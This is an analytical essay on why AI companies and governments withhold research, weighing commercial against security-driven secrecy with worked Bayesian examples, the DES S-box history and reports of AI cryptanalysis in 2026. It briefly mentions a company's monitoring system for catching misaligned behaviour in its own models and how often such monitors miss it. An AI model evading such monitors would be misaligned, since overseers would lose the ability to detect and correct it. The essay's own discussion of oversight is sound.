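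OpenAI became more open in some ways and less open in others in 2025. In August, it released open-weight models for the first time in almost six years. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* reports that researchers see the release as a response to Chinese competition. In December, OpenAI's transparency score was found to have dropped by 14 points. An analyst could therefore have concluded that OpenAI was becoming more open or more secretive, depending on whether they tracked only its weights or only its training details.

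### More results, fewer methods

AI companies now publish a lot about what their models can do. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 groups of mathematical results that its models had produced, but it included the prompts for only a few of the groups.

The missing prompts make it harder to learn how the model works best, though they do not make the theorems less certain, because mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how it was found. A prompt would show what information the model was given, whether a person had suggested the approach, and what another group would have to type to repeat the attempt with a different model. Readers would also need to know how many problems the model had tried. Solving 372 problems out of 400 shows a different ability from solving 372 out of 40,000, even though the list of solutions is the same. Farina and colleagues studied this kind of selection in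 their experiments.

Other kinds of results are harder to check than proofs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that companies tend to disclose evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but with little detail about their methods and little third-party involvement. Few report how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, although such overlap can raise a model's score. Without this information, readers have to take the company's word for the score.

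Announcements have become faster and less formal too. During the football World Cup final in July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, tweeted that he had used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, remarks that he chose a tweet over a preprint, so an index of papers would not have shown the result that evening. By 27 July the tweet had more than 39 million views.

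### The reasons companies give

The GPT-4 report gave competition and safety as reasons for withholding details. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason, though he expected safety to matter more as models improved. Withholding results to prevent misuse does not depend on having rivals, so it should also apply to results with no commercial value.

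Google DeepMind restricted publication mainly for competitive reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its internal review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the new rules allowing the company to release its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The company said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

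An embargo alone produces a temporary drop in publications. A group with 40 strategic papers a year would publish 20 in the first year of a six-month embargo and 40 every year after, provided it eventually released them all. If the number stayed low into a second year, the group would have to be holding papers longer, dropping them, or writing fewer. Outsiders can test for delays by comparing the experiment dates mentioned in papers with the publication dates.

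In 2023, Anthropic gave a third reason, saying that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI development across the field. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, assessed how quickly the company's models were improving. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, again on the grounds that it could speed up other developers' progress.

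This reason is hard to separate from competition, since anything that would speed up other developers would also help Anthropic's rivals. A company that cared only about its lead would redact many of the same pages as one that cared only about the pace of AI. They would differ over results that help everyone equally, or a discovery a rival has already made.

A redaction is also more informative than ordinary silence because it shows that something was withheld, whereas a silent company may have nothing to report. In this case, readers also know the subject of the redacted passage and the conclusion of an outsider who read the original. They cannot check METR's reasoning, but they are much better informed than if Anthropic had never given METR access.

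That depends on evaluators being free to publish conclusions that a company dislikes. In October 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. The worry is reasonable, since an evaluator with deep access will see valuable information. But if a company can veto a report, an analyst can no longer treat the company's silence and the evaluator's silence as independent evidence. Suppose she thinks an evaluator who is free to publish would report a serious problem 80% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. Hearing nothing then reduces the odds of a problem to 20% of what they were. If there is a 50% chance that the company would block such a report, hearing nothing reduces the odds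 only to 60% of what they were.

A company's stated reason for withholding something is weak evidence, because a company hiding a poor result would probably also cite competition. The kind of information it withholds is better evidence. Fear of rivals should lead companies to hide methods and advertise results, and on the whole they have done so. Embarrassment should lead them to leave out test scores instead. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of frontier models routinely report capability scores but rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, and competition does not explain that difference well. Safety concerns should lead companies to withhold information mainly in subjects such as biology and computer security, as with the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026.

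Companies may keep their training data secret partly to avoid helping people who sue them, though they seldom mention this motive. The Transparency Index has found them opaque about copyright, licences and personal information in all three editions, and several have been sued over the material they trained on. A list of sources would help the plaintiffs far more than it would help rivals.

### Safety research that stays inside

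There are several reasons to think AI companies don't publish all their safety research, even though they generally benefit when rivals' models are safe and publishing improves their reputation. Work on controlling a model often reveals how the company trained it, so a rule against disclosing training methods will also block some safety papers. Some findings are unflattering, which gives the company a reason to withhold them. And researchers at a company that releases a model every few months may never find the time to write up a technique that already works internally.

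A DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that the company had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, particularly GPT-4. The employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security vulnerabilities. These are anonymous accounts of a few papers, so they show that safety findings can go unpublished, but not how often this happens.

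Counts of published work cannot show how much AI companies have stopped publishing. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tested whether the volume of companies' safety publications matches their reputations, which put Anthropic first, Google DeepMind and OpenAI next, and xAI and the main Chinese laboratories towards the bottom. Such a count is useful for judging what companies contribute to everyone else, but it is a poor guide to how much safety research they do. If one company publishes 30 of its 40 safety projects and another publishes 10 of 40, the first appears to do three times as much.

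The proportion could also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a company does 100 projects on capabilities and 20 on safety, and publishes half of each, so that safety makes up 17% of its publications. If it then publishes only 10 capabilities projects but still publishes 10 safety projects, safety's share rises to 50%, and the company looks far more devoted to safety although its research has not changed.

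AI companies do publish some safety work in detail. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI described the layers of monitoring it uses to catch misaligned behaviour in its own models. To find what is missing, an outsider could list what a company must have studied to run such a system, such as how often the monitors miss such behaviour, and search for those specific results.

### Have blog posts replaced papers?

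Defenders of the companies can reply that the research has only moved from papers to other formats. Companies now announce much of it in blog posts, and with each major model they publish a system card, a long document on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Papers take months to write and review, and a model may be out of date within a year.

AI companies publish a good deal of material outside journals. OpenAI's list of publications has six items dated between 26 October and 6 November 2026, an average of one every two days. Going by their summaries, five cover subjects that would suit a paper: a benchmark for laboratory biology, another for everyday tasks, an automated system that found and patched 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the monitoring system, and results in mathematics. The sixth is about how engineers use OpenAI's products. None of the six is mainly about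 how the company trains its models.

The share of a fall in papers that the move to blogs can explain depends on how many posts report what a paper would have reported. Suppose a company used to publish 100 papers a year and now publishes 40, along with 60 posts. If five in six of those posts replace a paper, they account for 50 of the 60 missing papers, or 83% of the fall. If only one in three does, they account for 20, or 33%. Nobody seems to have matched companies' posts to the papers they might have been, so the move to blogs could explain anything from a modest part of the decline in the number of results to nearly all of it.

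A shift from papers to other formats can explain very little of the decline in detail about methods. The Transparency Index credits information wherever a company discloses it, including in posts and system cards, and the scores of Meta, Mistral and OpenAI still fell substantially. The AI Index also found that the leading laboratories had stopped giving parameter counts altogether, even though a parameter count fits on one line in any format.

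To find out what a particular company has stopped sharing, an analyst could take 20 of its older papers and 20 recent posts and ask a specialist whether each contains enough detail to repeat the work. Counting publications would miss the change. The GPT-4 report, for example, looks like a paper, with an abstract, figures and references, and any index that includes it shows that OpenAI published in March 2023.

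## Telling commercial secrecy from security-driven secrecy

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding information about GPT-4. A company may also withhold results because its government asked it to, and the government might forbid it to say so. Once an outsider has established that a silence is deliberate, it could therefore still be commercial secrecy, security-driven secrecy (a government requires or requests the silence on national security grounds), or safety withholding (a developer itself decides not to publish something it thinks others could misuse).

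### What each explanation predicts

A company that fears its rivals hides its methods but advertises its results. It decides alone, has no power over university researchers, and has much less reason for secrecy once the product is on sale. A government that fears foreign states may want to hide even the fact that something is possible, just as Szilard wanted to hide the fact that fission releases neutrons. It can approach several companies and universities at once, and it needs people with security clearances to handle what it classifies.

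A developer worried about misuse has reason to announce the danger, withhold the working details and tell the people who can repair the damage. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the company at first gave the model only to certain organisations, which used it to look for vulnerabilities.

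The table gives a rough probability of seeing each sign under each explanation. These probabilities are judgements, because nobody has counted such cases, so an analyst should check whether her conclusion still holds if she halves or doubles them.

| Sign | Commercial | Security-driven | Safety | Ratio, security to commercial | What can imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hides that a result exists | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | An unannounced product |
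| Rivals go silent on the topic within months | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.3 | A shared shortage or a price war |
| Independent academics go silent too | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6 | Companies hiring the academics |
| Someone withdraws published material | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 4 | A new website or an office quarrel |
| Silence ends when a product launches | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.25 | A launch that waited for official permission |
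| Clearances or government briefings appear | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 | Ordinary sales to a government |

Hiding a result's existence has a ratio of only 2 because companies also do it with unannounced products and unpatented processes. It is also very hard to observe, since an outsider cannot tell that a company is hiding something she has never heard of. She more often sees a company advertise a result but keep the method secret. That has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, so it counts mildly against a security motive.

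Rivals falling silent together is better evidence of security-driven secrecy, because a company that stays open when its competitors close attracts the researchers who want to publish. But a shared shortage or a price war can also make them all stop publishing in the same quarter. Silence among academics deserves the highest ratio in the table, since a company's trade secrets do not bind people who never worked there. The security figure is still only 0.3 because even a government seldom silences academics completely. An analyst should check where the missing academics went, because a company can empty a small field's journals by hiring six of its professors.

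Withdrawing published material does little to protect a trade secret, because any serious rival has already saved a copy. Foreign governments will have saved one too, but officials sometimes order a withdrawal anyway, to show that they have acted or to stop further copying.

A silence that continues after a product launches has a ratio of 0.85/0.4, or 2.1, in favor of security. This sign is almost useless when an AI company is withholding a training method. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 from the start without disclosing its size, and the commercial reason for withholding it did not end at launch. If only one in ten commercial silences about training methods ends at launch, and one in twenty security-driven silences does, a silence that continues has a ratio of 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06.

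Clearances and briefings similarly become weaker evidence as governments become customers. If four in ten commercially secretive companies employ cleared staff to serve a defence ministry, the ratio drops from 5 to 1.25. A job advertisement that requires a clearance then mostly shows that the company has a government contract.

### Signs with a common cause

It is tempting to multiply the ratios of all the signs that appear. Bayes' rule permits this only if, under each explanation, seeing one sign does not change the probability of seeing another. Otherwise, for signs A and B, and with S for security-driven and C for commercial secrecy, the combined ratio is

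P(A, B | S) / P(A, B | C) = [P(A | S) / P(A | C)] × [P(B | A, S) / P(B | A, C)]

The second bracket measures how much better security explains B among cases in which A has already appeared. If A is clearances and B is withdrawn pages, their ratios in the table are 5 and 4, which multiply to 20. But an ordinary contract to sell software to a defence ministry could produce both signs. The company's staff would apply for clearances, and its lawyers might take down some old pages after reading the confidentiality clause.

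If both signs appear in 4 of every 100 commercial silences and 16 of every 100 security-driven ones, the combined ratio is 16/4, or 4. This raises the analyst's estimate that the silence is security-driven from 10% to 31%, whereas multiplying the separate ratios for the two signs would have raised it to 69%. Once she knows about the clearances, the withdrawn pages lower her estimate slightly, because they follow clearances in 40% of commercial cases and only 32% of security-driven ones.

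She can avoid most of this trouble by asking, for each new sign, what single event would have produced both it and the signs she has already counted. If she can name a plausible event that involves no state secret, she should estimate how often it happens and count the signs as one.

### IBM's silence about DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a good test of the table because a member of the design team later explained the silence. IBM developed the cipher around 1974, after a banking customer asked for a way to protect messages to and from cash machines. The American government adopted it as a standard in 1977 and published the whole algorithm. IBM did not publish its reasons for the design, in particular how it had chosen the eight S-boxes. These are tables that each turn six bits into four, and without them the cipher could be broken with simple algebra. The NSA had advised IBM on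 the design, and many people suspected that the S-boxes hid a trap door, a planted weakness that would let the agency read messages.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gave the opposite explanation. IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM withheld the design criteria because publishing them would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers, and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

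The attack works by comparing two messages. Before a piece of a message enters an S-box, the cipher combines it with secret key bits by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the inputs are a and b and the key is c, then

(a ⊕ c) ⊕ (b ⊕ c) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so an attacker who chose the two messages knows the difference going into the S-box without knowing the key. If some output differences are much more common than others, he can trace a likely pattern through the cipher's sixteen rounds and work back to key bits. One of IBM's criteria limited this unevenness by requiring that, for any input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs produce the same output difference. The attacker's pattern then gets through each S-box on its path at most a quarter of the time, and other criteria forced it through many S-boxes.

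An analyst judging IBM's silence about the design of DES in 1980 would have started with a 10% prior for security-driven secrecy and treated the signs as independent. IBM was still quiet after the product was out, a ratio of 2.1, and it had worked with the NSA, a ratio of 5. But it had published the cipher and withheld only the reasoning behind it, as a company would to advertise a result and protect its method, so she would have used a ratio of 0.57 and reached about 40%. That third ratio would have been wrong, because IBM was hiding the existence of a whole branch of codebreaking. Had she known that, she would have used a ratio of 2 and reached 70%. The table's first row is open to this kind of mistake. DES is also an easy test, since anyone who draws up such a table today already knows why IBM was silent.

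The table would not have shown whether DES contained a planted weakness or a hidden strength, which was what people most wanted to know. Both are security-driven, and we would expect NSA involvement, unexplained tables and years of silence with either. Only a test of the cipher itself could distinguish them. Biham and Shamir discovered differential cryptanalysis independently and published it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. The technique broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to fifteen rounds faster than trying every key. Their later attack on the full sixteen rounds needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted by the victim's machine, which Coppersmith called infeasible.

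An encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL explains that S-boxes picked at random would have been far weaker. That is strong evidence against a trap door of this kind, although a designer could in theory block one attack and leave room for another. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but anyone can check the published tables against the criteria he listed.

The suspicion of NSA interference also had some basis. According to the same article, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. The NSA had weakened DES through its key length, which was public, while critics searched for the damage in the S-boxes.

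Academics who withhold a method only because they are still writing it up can look like a company protecting a trade secret. According to Coppersmith, Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES at a conference in 1989 without explaining how it worked.

### Cryptography papers and secret patents

Academic researchers were by then publishing openly on ciphers, and the NSA had worried about them for a decade. In 1978 the American patent office, acting for the defence agencies, imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. He and his university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order that year. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an arrangement with the universities. In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group, convened by the American Council on Education, recommended that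 authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication, though they could ignore its objections. Davida sat on the panel and dissented.

The plan resembled Breit's in 1940, but it left no comparable gap in the literature. Breit's colleagues had proposed censoring themselves and did so across a whole subject. Cryptographers distrusted the NSA, the agency objected to few papers, and the field kept growing, with an annual research conference at Santa Barbara from 1981. Suppose authors would have published 100 papers in a year and the NSA persuaded them to withhold three. On the Poisson model, the count varies by about ten papers up or down from year to year, so nobody could have detected the loss by counting. Continued academic publishing therefore shows that a government has not closed a field, but gives little indication of whether officials are reading the papers before publication.

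Secrecy orders on patents are more formal and still in use. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can have the patent office withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention, for a year at a time. In the early 2020s, roughly 6,000 orders were in force, and the patent office was adding about a hundred a year. Many cover work the government paid for.

An application's failure to appear eighteen months after filing is usually weak evidence of a secrecy order. The patent office receives around 600,000 applications a year, and American inventors who do not file abroad can ask it not to publish theirs. If one applicant in twenty does so, 30,000 applications go unpublished for that reason, compared with about 100 because of new secrecy orders. A missing application then has a 0.3% chance of being under a secrecy order. The chance must be higher in a field such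 as cryptography, but there is no public figure for how much higher.

### The American testing centre's missing reports

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests companies' AI models and used to publish some of its findings, but in 2026 it went quiet. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Security and bureaucratic rivalry are the main competing explanations for the silence, though commercial interests may also play a part.

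The first thing to disappear was a web page. On 5 May NIST, the centre's parent institute, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre test models before deployment. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that by the following Monday visitors to the page found an error message. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) cited a source who said staff were told to take the page down but not why.

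Withdrawn material has a ratio of 4 in the table, but a ratio near 1 seems more reasonable for this page. The page had been public for days and described agreements rather than test results, so removing it could hardly protect a secret. The removal fits better with the dispute Axios described over whether testing belonged in the Commerce Department or on the national security side of government. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* called the dispute a "knife fight" and added a third faction, officials who wanted as little regulation as possible.

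The security case became much stronger in June. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models, according to a senator's letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of that article mentions growing concern that models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

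The same summary also supports the rival explanation. The Journal described the executive order as a win for the Treasury secretary and for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. Others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. An official who wanted to take over CAISI's role would have given the same instruction as one who wanted to protect secrets.

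Leadership turnover and a small budget may later have been a third cause of the silence, since they would reduce what the centre published even if it were free to publish. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

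The length of the pause is more informative. If officials had only wanted time to carry out the order, reports should have resumed once the new system was ready. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September. The centre was still publishing nothing in November. The administration also refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This evidence makes an innocent delay less likely, but agencies can lawfully refuse such requests even when documents aren't classified, for example to protect internal deliberations or companies' trade secrets.

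The kind of report that stopped is evidence that security is not the whole explanation. CAISI had published research on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which Budd praised for helping businesses avoid them. Fear of exposing what American models can do would not explain why those reports stopped, but a fight over who speaks for the government would explain a halt to all reports. The evidence is modest, because an intelligence agency might also want to keep a Chinese model's flaws secret.

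If the secrecy came from a rivalry over control of the centre, publication should become easier once Cairncross has control. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and another White House official to co-manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Associated Press found no reports four weeks later, but that was too soon to tell, because a centre that normally published six reports a year would publish nothing in 61% of months. For now, the most likely explanation is that security gave the officials a genuine reason for secrecy and rivalry made them readier to act on it.

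### Six late models from four companies

The claim that Chinese AI companies all stopped releasing model weights at the same time is weaker from the start. *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026), an unsigned post from early April, listed six models whose weights had not appeared. It said that the companies had all promised, in strikingly similar words, to release them later, but it quoted none of the statements. Its possible explanations were pressure from regulators, a change of commercial strategy and direct coordination. Most Chinese laboratories were still publishing their weights in March, so a sudden common halt would have been remarkable.

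Three of the six models belonged to Z.ai and the others to MiniMax, Alibaba and Xiaomi, so there were at most four separate decisions, and these had plenty of causes in common. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed the change to money, since Chinese companies had far less funding than American ones and free weights did not pay for chips. It noted that Z.ai was selling GLM-5-Turbo, one of the six, as a closed product. A personal post, *Chinese AI model delays end casual open weight era*, suggested that companies moving to less familiar Chinese chips would run into trouble at the same time, without any official instruction. That is plausible, but the post is weak evidence that it happened.

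Shared causes put a ceiling on what the coincidence can prove. Suppose an official instruction would make each company delay with probability 0.9. Without one, there is a 30% chance of some common commercial pressure that would have the same effect, and otherwise each company delays independently with probability 0.3. The ratio for all four delaying is

0.9⁴ / (0.3 × 0.9⁴ + 0.7 × 0.3⁴) = 3.2

The ratio cannot rise above 1/0.3, or 3.3, however many companies join in. An analyst who treated the six models as independent signs would raise 1.9 to the sixth power and get about 43. From a prior of 5%, her estimate of the probability of an official instruction would rise to 70%, when it should rise only to 15%.

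Other releases lower that 15% estimate. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April and DeepSeek released V4 with its weights on the 24th, according to the podcast Own Your Mind (2026), so two of the best-known laboratories had not stopped. By July the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, three of them from Xiaomi, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* described a further wave of open-weight updates in August. If the chance of such a recovery was 0.3 after an official instruction and 0.8 without one, the estimate falls to 6%, almost back to where it began.

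Alibaba is the exception, and sources disagree about how much it changed. In August, The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* called it the only company to have stepped back from an open flagship, with Qwen-3.7, and noted its promise to open the next version. Own Your Mind, however, dates Alibaba's closed flagships to June 2024. If that is right, there was no reason to expect the flagship's weights in April 2026, and their absence needs no explanation.

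Later news can make earlier delays look like the effect of a policy that had not yet been decided. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that in July three people told Reuters that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. These meetings are weak evidence that such a policy caused the April delays, because they took place about two months later and the officials had not settled what to restrict, or whether to restrict anything. They would have had less to discuss if they had already told the companies to stop.

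### China's draft export controls

In October the Chinese government proposed controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which explained that the controls would cover transferring a restricted model's technology abroad or deploying it on foreign servers. Foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

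This is a declared security measure, so nobody has to infer that it exists. It is harder to infer why a particular company has stopped releasing weights. Under the draft rules, a company that lacked permission would withhold its weights and keep selling access over the internet, but so would a company that had simply decided to make more money. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore close to 1, and watching the company's foreign releases for longer will not improve it.

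How a Chinese company treats customers at home might show whether its secrecy is commercial or security-driven. A company that gives its weights to Chinese customers but refuses foreign ones is probably following a rule, since it could have charged both. According to The Straits Times, legal experts at a meeting in May had proposed a similar rule for the most sensitive models, requiring companies to keep them inside China or not release them at all.

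The state-affiliated account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. If either company now held back a model covered by its registration, commercial reasons would become more likely. A third company's absence from the announcement shows very little, because it may not have applied, it may still be waiting, or officials may have refused it. A state-affiliated account also has more reason to publicise approvals than refusals.

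It is also unclear how strictly the government will use its powers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that Xi Jinping's speech in July put openness first among four principles and security and control second. Webster thought Beijing wanted both and had not decided how to balance them. It would be premature for an analyst to assume that the commerce ministry is behind every Chinese model that is closed from now on.

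### When motives coincide

A company may welcome a security reason for keeping a trade secret, because it can then truthfully tell researchers who want to publish that it has no choice. Moonshot's technicians told The Strategist's contributor in May that the research team favoured open models while the marketing team wanted the revenue from closed ones. An export rule would settle that argument in marketing's favour. The company would then have no single motive for secrecy, because the research team would be keeping the models closed to comply with the rule, while marketing had wanted them closed anyway.

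Commercial and security motives are easiest to tell apart when they would lead a company to do opposite things. In June 2026 the American government ordered that foreign nationals should have no access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Disabling its best products worldwide would not give a company an advantage over competitors. After Anthropic added safeguards, the government lifted the controls on Fable, and the company's commercial incentive was to bring it back. However, the shutdown was much wider than the order, so an outsider who inferred the order's terms from the shutdown would have wrongly concluded that the government had banned Americans too.

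Mythos is harder to interpret. Anthropic first restricted it by choice, but in July it was because of the government that only some "trusted" American organisations could use it. Someone who followed only the list of users would have seen limited access in both periods and missed the change from withholding for safety to security-driven secrecy, much as the American journals looked the same before and after Roosevelt's order to explore a bomb.

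When commercial and security motives could both explain a silence, the analyst can wait for one of them to lapse. If a rival publishes the same method, the commercial reason for hiding it mostly disappears, and continued silence suggests another reason. If a government declassifies a subject and the company still says nothing, the company probably had reasons of its own. The security reason for secrecy about DES weakened once outsiders had published differential cryptanalysis, and Coppersmith's explanation followed within a few years.

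Sometimes the commercial and security reasons for secrecy both persist. The leading American AI companies want to keep their training methods from Chinese competitors, and the American government wants to keep them from China. The same engineers in Hangzhou and Beijing are both commercial rivals and foreign adversaries, so the companies and the government have reason to hide the same details from the same people for as long as the American lead lasts. If Washington privately asked a company to stay silent, an outsider would see no difference, because the company already had its own reasons to do so. An analyst can be confident that the silence is deliberate, but her estimate of who wanted it should stay at its prior until a leak, a lawsuit or a former employee provides new evidence. That can take years, as it did for critics of DES, who waited seventeen years after its adoption for Coppersmith's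 account.

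## A worked case on AI and code-breaking research in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, according to several news reports, the NSA asked leading American AI companies to pause their research on cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes. Some outsiders had already noticed that the companies' large output of new mathematics contained no cryptography, and had written down what they inferred from it. In December the companies confirmed part of the story, so an analyst can compare the inferences the silence justified at the time with what came out later.

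| When (2026) | What outsiders could see | What later reports added |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic publishes new attacks found by one of its models | The companies and the government begin private talks |
| October | OpenAI releases hundreds of mathematical results, apparently none in cryptography | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold |
| Early November | Google DeepMind announces two weaknesses in an old size of RSA key | Google's cryptography research comes to a standstill that month |
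| 25–29 November | Scott Aaronson says the companies are holding back major results | The NSA had made its request before the rumours spread |
| 30 November | Anthropic releases its lattice papers, and The Information reports a pause at OpenAI | |
| 2 December | The NSA urges an immediate move to newer encryption | Unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic lay behind the warning |

### What outsiders could see by mid-November

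Anthropic had given outsiders a reason to expect more cryptanalysis. In late July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* announced two main findings by the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. The other was a faster attack on a cut-down version of AES, the cipher that protects card payments and Wi-Fi. Neither finding broke a system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) pointed out that HAWK was only a proposal, although it was some way towards becoming a standard. Anthropic also said that it had since broadened its search and begun to find other attacks.

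An observer should not have expected those other attacks to be published very soon. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June, at least four weeks before publishing it, and a flaw in a widely used system would need a longer delay. The company had also given the US government advance copies. Contact with officials can be a sign of secrecy for security reasons, but here it was already routine.

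Anthropic did publish cryptography research in October, tracing the seeds of the NSA's elliptic curves, but that work contained no attack. In early November Google DeepMind announced that AI agents under human supervision had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys, a size that current systems have mostly abandoned. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) also mentions that an Anthropic engineer had used Claude in September to help factor a 270-digit number, which was a feat of organising computers and involved no new algorithm.

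The silence on 15 November was only partial, because Google was still announcing results. Anthropic appeared to have published no new attack since July, and OpenAI's big October release apparently contained no cryptography.

### Who noticed the missing cryptography

People remarked on the gap within weeks. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote about OpenAI's release the day after it appeared, in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). On 22 October, Birch (2026) discussed the post in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* and asked where the cryptography was. According to Birch, Aaronson had also reported sources saying that the companies had quietly begun testing whether their newest internal models could break important protocols. The gap therefore came to public attention along with these sources' claim.

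The absence of cryptanalysis results was probably not very surprising. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 results covered most broad areas of mathematics and came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. If 1% of such results normally concern cryptanalysis, we would expect 3.7 of them, and the chance of seeing none is 2.4% on the Poisson model. If the normal share is 0.2%, the chance is 48%. The lower share seems more realistic, because collections of open problems mostly contain conjectures to prove or refute, and few of the problems involve breaking a particular cipher. An observer would have needed the list of all 4,000 problems to make a better estimate.

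Birch's own explanation was that a company able to break important protocols would have no reason to tell anyone. He compared this to the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, a German offer of alliance to Mexico that British codebreakers read and then arranged to leak without revealing how they had got it. The comparison is imperfect because Britain wanted Germany to keep using a broken code, whereas an AI company depends on the same encryption as everyone else and benefits when people replace broken encryption. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about their problem immediately.

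In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, Cook (2026) wrote on 28 November that cryptography was conspicuously missing from the areas with recent AI-assisted proofs. He rightly treated this as evidence, but not proof, that the companies were holding results back. He then argued for doubt on the grounds that proving something everyone already believes, such as the Riemann hypothesis, breaks no encryption, because an attack needs a new idea. This argument was already weak by then. Anthropic's model had come up with new attacks in July, and 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, so the models were doing more than confirming what people believed.

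### The late-November rumours

On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain", from multiple reliable sources, that the companies were "sitting on one or more bombshells" in cryptanalysis. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a page that tracked the claims, also quotes him as saying that he was much less confident about what the bombshells were and did not want to be responsible for spreading unverified rumours. Elon Musk and others amplified the story, and by the weekend it had become a rumour that AI could factor large numbers quickly, which would threaten RSA.

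Two days later, in *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had specific information that a major theoretical breakthrough was about to appear, and that it would not endanger any system in use. He had also heard many rumours of more dangerous results but knew nothing specific about them. He took the rumours seriously because earlier ones about mathematics at the companies had proved correct, and because he thought it would be astonishing luck if every current protocol survived such capable models. The second reason is a sensible argument for a high prior, but the first is harder to weigh because nobody seems to have counted the rumours that proved false.

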